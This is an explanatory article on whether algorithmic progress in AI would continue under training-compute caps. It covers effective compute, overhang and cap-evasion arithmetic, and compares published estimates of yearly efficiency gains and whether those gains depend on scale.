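# Whether algorithmic progress continues under training-compute caps

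## Compute caps, effective compute and the overhang argument

A training-compute cap is a legal or agreed upper limit on the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence model. Advocates hope caps will slow or stop the development of dangerously capable systems by restricting an input that governments can measure. But capability also depends on methods, and researchers keep finding ones that reach the same capability with less computation. People who study the question disagree about how far this progress would continue under a cap.

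Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures hardware speed. An H100, the Nvidia chip that writers on caps commonly use as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Real clusters run well below full speed, so they would take longer.

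Developers spend on this scale because larger training runs have reliably given them more capable models. A developer first pretrains a model to predict a very large body of data, and researchers track its loss, which measures how badly it predicts data they held back. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published the company's internal loss figures, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. Part of that fall came from bigger runs and the rest from better methods, but the loss figures alone do not show how much each contributed. A compute cap directly limits the gains from bigger runs, but its effect on progress in methods is much harder to predict.

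### What a cap can limit

The simplest cap limits the compute used in a single training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with such a cap. It was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI much smarter than humans as an extinction threat. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This ceiling is low enough that some existing models exceed it. By the estimates the paper uses, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose to limit compute because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors might be able to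 find and monitor.

A per-run cap does not limit the number of runs, so a developer could train a thousand models just beneath it and learn something from each. Limiting a developer's total compute would close that gap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a version of this in which a company may use only a set share of its compute, 15% in their main example, to make its models more capable. Training, experiments, data generation and internal use of AI for research all count towards the share. Because the limit is a share, the permitted amount still grows as the company buys more chips.

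A hardware cap limits the machines and therefore their combined speed, so the total compute it permits depends on how long the owner is willing to run them. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s at full speed would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week and would need two years to reach 10^24. Proposals often combine types of cap, as Scher and colleagues' does. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that drafters can write a threshold as either total FLOP or FLOP/s.

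The choice of cap affects research as well as enforcement. A per-run cap does little to limit someone who wants to test many ideas in small models, but either of the other caps may limit them a great deal.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods, software or data that let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading because much of the improvement may come from better training data, so the research organisation Epoch AI prefers "software progress" in its newsletter on the subject.

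Suppose a developer needs 10^25 FLOP to train a model to a certain level of performance, and a new way of filtering the training data halves that to 5 × 10^24. Equivalently, a developer who still uses 10^25 FLOP now gets a model that would have needed 2 × 10^25 under the old method.

The factor of two is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older method's compute would have to increase to match a newer method. Davidson and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) to compare improvements that developers make after the main training run. They searched published results for a smaller model with the improvement that outperformed a larger model without it, preferably one of the same design, and calculated the gain from the difference in training compute.

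*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new algorithm more generally, as a function f(C) such that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C. Because the gain is a function of compute rather than a single number, the same innovation can have a gain of two in a small model and a much larger gain in a large one.

Effective compute puts the two sources of capability together:

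E = A × C

Here C is training compute, A is the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method, and E is the compute that the reference method would have needed for the same result. In an early example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by an estimated 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

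A regulator can estimate C from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but A is defined only relative to a reference model and a measure of performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that using effective compute in law requires someone to choose that measure, which might be loss on a certain dataset, and that the result tracks danger only as well as the measure does. This is a good reason to write caps in plain FLOP, but those caps go out of date because they don't account for changes in A.

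### Four years under a fixed cap

If a cap limits every training run to 10^26 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency, A, triples each year, then after t years the largest permitted run has an effective compute of 3^t × 10^26. To keep effective compute at its starting level, the authorities would have to divide the cap by three each year.

| Years after the cap begins | Gain in efficiency (A) | Effective compute if the cap stays at 10^26 FLOP | Cap that would hold effective compute constant |
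|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^26 | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | 9 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 | 27 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 4 | 81 | 8.1 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

Effective compute grows 81-fold in four years, even though no training run uses more compute than before. The last column is politically awkward because a cap lowered to offset this growth would start at 25 times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and end up forbidding a run that used a third of R1's compute.

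Enforcement gets harder as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. By the arithmetic above, a run of 10^26 FLOP keeps 10,000 H100s busy for 116 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a facility with about that many chips. A run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period needs only roughly 120. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through compute would probably become infeasible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This would keep the threshold current, but inspectors would still have to find ever smaller clusters.

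The threefold yearly gain is an assumption, chosen because it is easy to work with and falls within the very wide range of published estimates. The outcome is sensitive to this choice. Four years of progress multiply effective compute by 16 if the yearly gain is twofold, and by 10,000 if it is tenfold. In the tenfold case, the cap that holds effective compute constant falls to 10^22 FLOP.

A less visible assumption is that A and C are independent, so that an innovation multiplies efficiency by the same factor in small and large models, and efficiency keeps improving whether or not anyone trains very large ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on effective compute but acknowledges this weakness. It describes a hypothetical innovation that saves a factor of two in a model with 10^5 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a factor of ten in a model with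 10^15. If many innovations are like that, some of the measured growth in A comes from growth in C, and a cap would remove that part.

The equation also merges two kinds of improvement. Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has, while frontier progress raises the capability of the most advanced models. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. But as Epoch AI points out, it does not let a developer whose largest run so far is 10^25 FLOP reach a higher capability with another 10^25. An 81-fold gain made up mostly of distillation would spread existing abilities to many more actors without making the best model much more capable. That may be worse than frontier progress for a government worried about terrorists, but it is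 plainly better for one worried about superintelligence.

### Rising under the cap, jumping at its end

The arithmetic implies that capability rises while the cap is in force. Scher and colleagues' treaty therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as compute, on the ground that models could otherwise keep improving beneath the threshold.

A separate worry is that capabilities could jump when the cap ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the amount by which leading laboratories could rapidly improve their models, above all through larger training runs, if they chose to and no rule prevented it. Its central example is a cap. Suppose chip factories keep working through the four years covered by the table, so that by the end a developer could afford a run a hundred times larger than the law permits. If the government then repeals the cap overnight,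 effective compute can rise a hundredfold as fast as the developer can organise the training. The 81-fold efficiency gain does not add to this jump, because developers have already been using it. Algorithms add to the jump only if they had gone unused, for instance because they help only in models too large for the cap.

An overhang requires spare capacity, a cap that ends or fails suddenly, and laboratories that are able to use the compute they were denied. If the authorities raise the cap in steps, the same capacity is released slowly. AI Impacts describes two simplified scenarios. In the first, an underlying curve of progress continues during the restriction, and developers jump back up to it when the restriction ends. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate and developers never make up the lost time. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two and leans somewhat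 against a full recovery, because a run of 10^28 FLOP goes better for people who did one of 10^27 the year before, and because revenue, investment and AI tools for research would all have grown more slowly during the restriction.

Some people also argue that a cap would shift talent and money from scaling to algorithms, making A grow faster than before. AI Impacts is sceptical, which seems reasonable. If a laboratory could have made much faster algorithmic progress by moving staff into that work, it already had strong commercial reasons to do so.

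### The claim that a cap slows algorithms too

The steady climb in the table requires researchers to keep finding improvements at the historical pace. Some people argue that they could not, because algorithmic progress depends largely on compute. On this view, researchers have many ideas, most of which fail, and they use large experiments to find out which ones work. The historical rates of improvement come from years when laboratories' compute for experiments kept growing, so these critics would not expect the same rates if compute were frozen.

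Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI adds that some of the most valuable methods of recent years, such as training a model on people's judgements of its answers, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2. Researchers could have thought of these methods earlier, but they would have needed a large model to show that they worked.

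However, researchers routinely run many small experiments, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate, and a ban on very large runs would leave most of this work untouched. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined what fraction of a catalogue of past innovations could have been developed under caps of various sizes, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. One limit of this method is that it gives minor and major innovations equal weight. Pachocki grants that deep learning relies on experiment more than mathematics does, but he also sees in it "a long history of simple insights being missed for years", and he thinks AI systems could begin to find many such insights as early as 2027. If he is right, a shortage of ideas has held the field back more than those who stress large experiments suppose.

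The dispute gained practical importance in 2026, when leading laboratories and researchers began to propose limits on frontier development. Pachocki called for developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models better, and Larsen and Dean published their 15% cap the same month. Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all.

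How much such research can make up for a compute cap over years, rather than weeks, depends on several partly measurable facts. One is how fast methods have improved, and how much of that improvement came from applying a few innovations at ever larger scale. Another is how much compute researchers need to find an improvement and confirm that it works, and whether more people, or AI systems doing the work of people, could get by with fewer experiments. Gains made after pretraining may need far less compute than pretraining itself, or may soon need just as much. What happens when a cap ends depends on how much unused hardware has accumulated and how quickly a laboratory that has never trained above the limit could learn to use it.

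## How fast algorithms have improved

Published estimates of how much training efficiency improves each year range from about 1.6-fold to about 60-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress on a fixed stock of compute. It finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency gains would resolve more of the model's uncertainty than knowing all the other inputs combined. Some of the spread between estimates is noise, but much of it arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean different things.

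### Compute needed to reach a fixed score

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in the 2020 paper that also gave the 7.5-million-fold estimate of effective compute. They rebuilt popular open-source models released after AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, and recorded how much compute each needed to match its accuracy. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is a gain of 1.7-fold a year.

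Because Hernandez and Brown trained the models themselves, they knew how much compute each one used. The weakness of their method is that the result depends on which performance level they chose. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, also on computer vision, showed that choosing an easy or a difficult threshold can change the estimated pace of progress by about a factor of ten. If the threshold is very high, an old method might need an impractical amount of compute to reach it, and almost all the improvement is then attributed to better algorithms.

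Outsiders can rarely retrain large language models, so they rely on published scores and estimates of training compute. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) uses this approach to compare models from 2023 to 2025 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each of a dozen score levels, Scher took the models that had set a new record for low training compute and fitted a line through them. The estimated reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted by his confidence in each level was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

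Each line runs through only two to eight record-setting models, and starting with a model that used compute inefficiently makes it far too steep. In Scher's own example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in his data to score 45, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less compute. A week of research could not plausibly explain that saving. A commenter argued that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which also used a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold.

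Other biases are harder to remove. Developers have often trained newer models with the benchmarks in mind. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, score higher by using more compute when they answer, which isn't counted in training compute. Scher also mostly omits post-training from his compute figures, though he thinks it was too small in most of these models to matter. His own overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The same commenter called the method unreliable but expected the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall about 13-fold in the following year.

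A simpler method is to compare the performance of models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the way MMLU scores rise with compute in other GPT models to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

### Regression over many historical models

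Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a threshold by fitting one formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They used each model's loss on standard collections of text and began from a scaling law:

L = L₀ + p/N^α + q/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and L₀, p and q are constants. The exponents α and β set how quickly loss falls as N and D grow. To account for better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a model from 2023 behaves like an older model with more parameters and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the growth rates of the two effective values gives the growth rate of efficiency.

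One estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. People usually round the central figure to threefold, and the two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appears to be the same interval. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

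Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 22,000-fold, while the physical compute of training runs grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues (2024) call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation. Their data include no gain of even 10,000-fold, and they say their results are not compelling evidence that anyone can train an extremely small model to match a very large one.

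Better methods and bigger training runs arrived together, so any regression of this kind has difficulty separating their effects. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that the resulting estimate can be too low or too high. The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. If the laboratories with the best methods also gather the most data, anyone fitting the formula will credit the data with improvements that came from the methods, and the estimate of progress will be too low. But better methods may also let a laboratory build the best product with less data than its rivals, in which case the estimate will be too high. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between quality of methods and data size produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of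 −0.5 produced one of 93%.

One piece of evidence suggests that the published figure is too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' regression gave about 0.04. Because β is in the denominator of the estimated growth rate, using 0.04 instead of 0.37 makes the rate about nine times larger. Correcting the whole estimate for this would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, or a gain of about 12% a year.

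Whitfill offers this correction as a first pass, since the experiments and the regression could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. A gain of 12% a year is also hard to reconcile with the comparison between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. The correction is a good reason to doubt that "threefold a year" is precise, but it is a poor basis for a replacement figure.

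### A common scale built from many benchmarks

Benchmarks go out of date quickly because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each.

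To get from capability to algorithmic progress, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained at different sizes with the same algorithms and data. Differences within such a family should come from compute alone, which removes much of the confusion between scale and methods. Among leading models that did not rely on distillation, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the yearly gain in efficiency is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

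The trouble is that only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The result depends heavily on which one supplies k:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

A low k means that extra compute helps less, so better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. The researchers do not know why the result for Llama 3.1 is so different. They are suspicious of this result but found no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1- to 50-fold. They also assumed that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this.

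Estimates from 2026 have not narrowed the range much. *The Closing Window* cites figures from 3- to 60-fold. A writer in Epoch AI's newsletter reviewed the literature, including an estimate of threefold (2 to 40) by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and settled on about tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He admits that his number could change from day to day.

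### Why catch-up is faster than frontier progress

Scher's estimates concern catch-up progress, which should be faster than progress at the frontier for several reasons. The first developer to reach a capability shows everyone else that it is possible, and its methods often leak. Other developers can also distil its model into smaller ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT for about 3% of the training compute, but this apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency disappears if the compute used to train BERT is included. The first model to reach a level of capability may also have used more compute than it needed, as Grok 3 did.

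Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both kinds of progress in a data set of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to training compute, release period and developer. Improvements shared across the field made compute 7.5 times more effective between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.4-fold a year. The least compute any major developer used to reach a low fixed score (15% after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold, or at least sixfold a year. When smaller developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

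Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. Frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold, which adds about 2.9, while the 7.5-fold shared gain adds only about 0.7. They conclude that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing at its historical pace.

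However, their starting point exaggerates the role of compute. The best model in their first period is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger and more expensive model, in March 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, a 5,000-fold increase takes more than five years. If methods also improve 3.4-fold a year, compute supplies a little under 60% of the growth in effective compute.

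The split is similar on Ho and colleagues' common capability scale. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, of which better methods would have supplied around 0.3 with training compute held fixed. A cap that froze the size of the largest training runs but left research undisturbed would therefore cut frontier progress roughly in half. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which was 1.05 units, would then take about three and a half years. The plausible range for the yearly gain from better methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the same improvement could take anywhere from about two years to ten. These projections assume that methods keep improving as fast as they did while compute was growing.

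For a government worried about the spread of dangerous capabilities, the catch-up rate is the relevant measure. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to reproduce it falls 60-fold a year, a developer could do so with 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, after about 13 months. At 16-fold a year it would take 20 months, and at threefold more than four years. Stopping all larger training runs would not prevent this, because developers could still use existing strong models to train new ones.

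If the concern is that the most advanced models will become too capable, the frontier rate is the relevant one, and roughly three- to sixfold a year is the better starting point for estimating the effects of a cap. Using 60-fold a year would badly overstate the danger, because that figure includes gains from distillation.

### Architecture, data or hardware use

GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2. Yet the two models are fairly similar in design, and Epoch AI finds it hard to see how the changes in architecture could explain so large a factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from MIT researchers, proposes that a few changes became more valuable as training runs grew. That may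 explain part of the gain, and data probably explains another part.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued from his experience in the field that better data explains most of the improvement. His best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs vastly better than Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering material, much of it close to what benchmarks test. Millidge acknowledged that he had no detailed evidence, and proposed testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

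Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest data came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the newest was a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51 per year. Switching from the oldest recipe to the newest reduced it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 per year.

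Together, the newest recipe and data gained only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding separate effects for recipe and data explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But their compute gains must overlap a good deal.

The experiment is the most direct evidence on the question, but its training runs were ten million times smaller than one of 10^26 FLOP. Patel and Han think that filtering may matter less in large models, which can learn more from mediocre text and need more text than a strict filter leaves. They add that many improvements in model design were valuable because they kept large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment cannot detect. Their test is also narrow, consisting mostly of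 multiple-choice questions in English. This probably explains why a collection rich in code, patents and scientific papers scored worse than the Reddit-linked pages from 2019. The study leaves out synthetic data and material written by paid experts, on which laboratories now spend heavily.

It also matters whether researchers measure loss or benchmark scores. Training data that resembles exam questions can greatly raise exam scores without making a model much better at predicting ordinary text. Millidge's argument therefore applies better to the estimates by Scher and by Mertens and colleagues, which use benchmarks, than to the 8.4-month halving time, which is based on loss. Data may still explain part of that halving time, since Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of cleaner data from that of algorithms that use data better.

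Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, broke the progress down differently in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). In his account, the core learning algorithm improved through the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and through a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. He thinks other improvements to the algorithm add up to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes the rest of the progress to better data, techniques for handling long documents, and changes that efficiency figures describe poorly, such as reasoning.

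Byrnes also counts engineering that gets more out of the hardware, and he thinks people mistake much of it for algorithmic progress. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that algorithmic gains were running at about fourfold a year. Byrnes points out that this rate would give 16,000-fold over seven years, and he suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, and because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, utilization drops to 40% until clever engineering restores it. The company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though it has only recovered its earlier utilization and has already counted the new chips as extra compute. Such gains are also limited, because utilization can't exceed 100%. They would let a developer with limited hardware train somewhat larger models, but would not help one facing a limit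 on total FLOP.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from the learning algorithm, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. On his figures, the algorithm and data improvements together reduced the FLOP needed 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year.

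That is close to Patel and Han's 1.57-fold, and both comparisons involve models that are tiny by current standards. Most estimates that include the largest models are higher. This may be because of differences in benchmarks and post-training, or because some innovations save more compute in larger training runs.

In the table, yearly figures are conversions where the source gives only a total or a halving time.

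| Estimate | Period | Quantity measured | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Compute to match AlexNet at image recognition | 1.7× (44× in total) | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Compute to reach a given loss, pretraining only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%); 1.5–64× with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | To late 2025 | Compute to reach a given capability, leading models without distillation | 6× | 1–50× across Llama families |
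| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catch-up: least compute to reach a given index score | 16× (median) to 57× (weighted); overall judgement 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | Late 2022 to early 2025 | Compute to reach a given MMLU-Pro score, average across the field | 3.4× (7.5× in total) | – |
| Mertens and colleagues, catch-up | Early 2023 to early 2025 | Least compute for a 15% score, major developers | At least 6× (50× in total) | – |
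| Epoch AI | Judgement made in 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Public recipes and data, runs up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |
| Byrnes | 2018–2026 | Core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction | About 1.3× | – |

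## Whether efficiency gains depend on scale

If some innovations save more compute in larger training runs, part of the measured progress came from growth in the size of the runs. Researchers compare the scaling curves of old and new methods to find out how large that part is.

### Parallel and steeper curves

A scaling curve shows how loss falls as a developer puts more training compute into models built with the same method. Some loss always remains, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss above that floor usually follows a power law:

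loss above the floor = a / C^α

Here C is training compute, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, and α sets how steeply it falls.

Suppose a newer method has the constants b and β. If a developer spends C on a model built with it, the older method would need G × C to reach the same loss, where G is the compute-equivalent gain. Setting a / (G × C)^α equal to b / C^β and solving for G gives

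G(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, the two lines are parallel and the power of C is zero, so the newer method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If β is larger, the newer method's line is steeper and the gain grows with compute.

For example, if α is 0.10 and β is 0.13, the gain grows as C^0.3, so it doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If the newer method gives a twofold gain at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is 32-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 512-fold at 10^26 FLOP. If the lines were parallel, the gain would be twofold at all three scales.

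When a design's advantage grows with scale, someone who tracks only the leading models could mistake that growth for new discoveries. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines that developers adopt a better design in 2018 and then only train larger models until 2025. If the design's advantage is ten times greater at the 2025 scale than at the 2018 scale, a regression over historical models will show an additional tenfold gain from algorithmic progress, even though the algorithms did not change after 2018.

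### Many small improvements

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT looked for this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which innovations could account for the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' trend. In a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

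Most of the differences were small. The largest came from normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Normalising before each layer's calculation instead of after it improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87. Replacing a simpler optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) with a modern one gave a factor of 1.67. A newer way of encoding each word's position gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

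These savings also overlap, so their combined gain is smaller than the product of the individual gains. Before the Transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). If the individual gains simply multiplied, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly and found it was 7.9 times as efficient. For four improvements made after 2017, the individual gains multiply to 3.55, but the measured total was 1.33.

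Their explanation is that engineers design the parts of a model to work together, so a single old part hurts performance more in a new model than in the models it was designed for. Comparing individual training curves instead of fitted scaling lines changes the totals from 7.9 to 5.9 and from 1.33 to 2.7. With either method, multiplying separately published savings together is likely to overestimate the total.

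Some innovations are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. They counted a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which split part of the network into many "experts" and use only a few for each piece of text. They also counted up to threefold from better data and about 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into pieces. Multiplied by the measured 7.9-fold gain, these come to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

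### LSTMs and Transformers at increasing scale

To test whether scale could explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes on the same web text. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, because a badly chosen rate can make a good design look poor.

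| Type of model | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with four older components | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

The lines for the two Transformers are almost parallel, so the improvements made since 2017 reduce the compute needed by about the same proportion at every scale tested. Changing the optimiser also made little difference to the slope. But the LSTM's line is clearly shallower. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a poor level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. With these exponents, the formula above implies that the advantage grows about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

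Earlier evidence on scaling slopes is mixed. Several studies found that changing the architecture or optimiser barely affected the slope, but Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs in speech models.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Does the gain grow with scale? |
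|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla (a correction to the balance between model size and data) | 3.7× | Yes |
| Mixture of experts and other improvements to the Transformer | 2.6× | No, by their estimate |
| All together | 3,360× | |

Because the gains multiply, their shares are measured in logarithms, and the two changes that grow with scale account for 88% of the total. A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year. This is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and better data could be one reason for the gap. At 10^16 FLOP, the total may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years. Developers with small budgets therefore gained far less from the same innovations.

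Higher figures from an earlier version of the paper still circulate. A summary from MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where most of the researchers work, extrapolates to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and attributes 91% of the gains to the two changes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. The current version stops at a lower level of compute and estimates the Transformer's advantage at 2017 scales as 77-fold, down from 91-fold.

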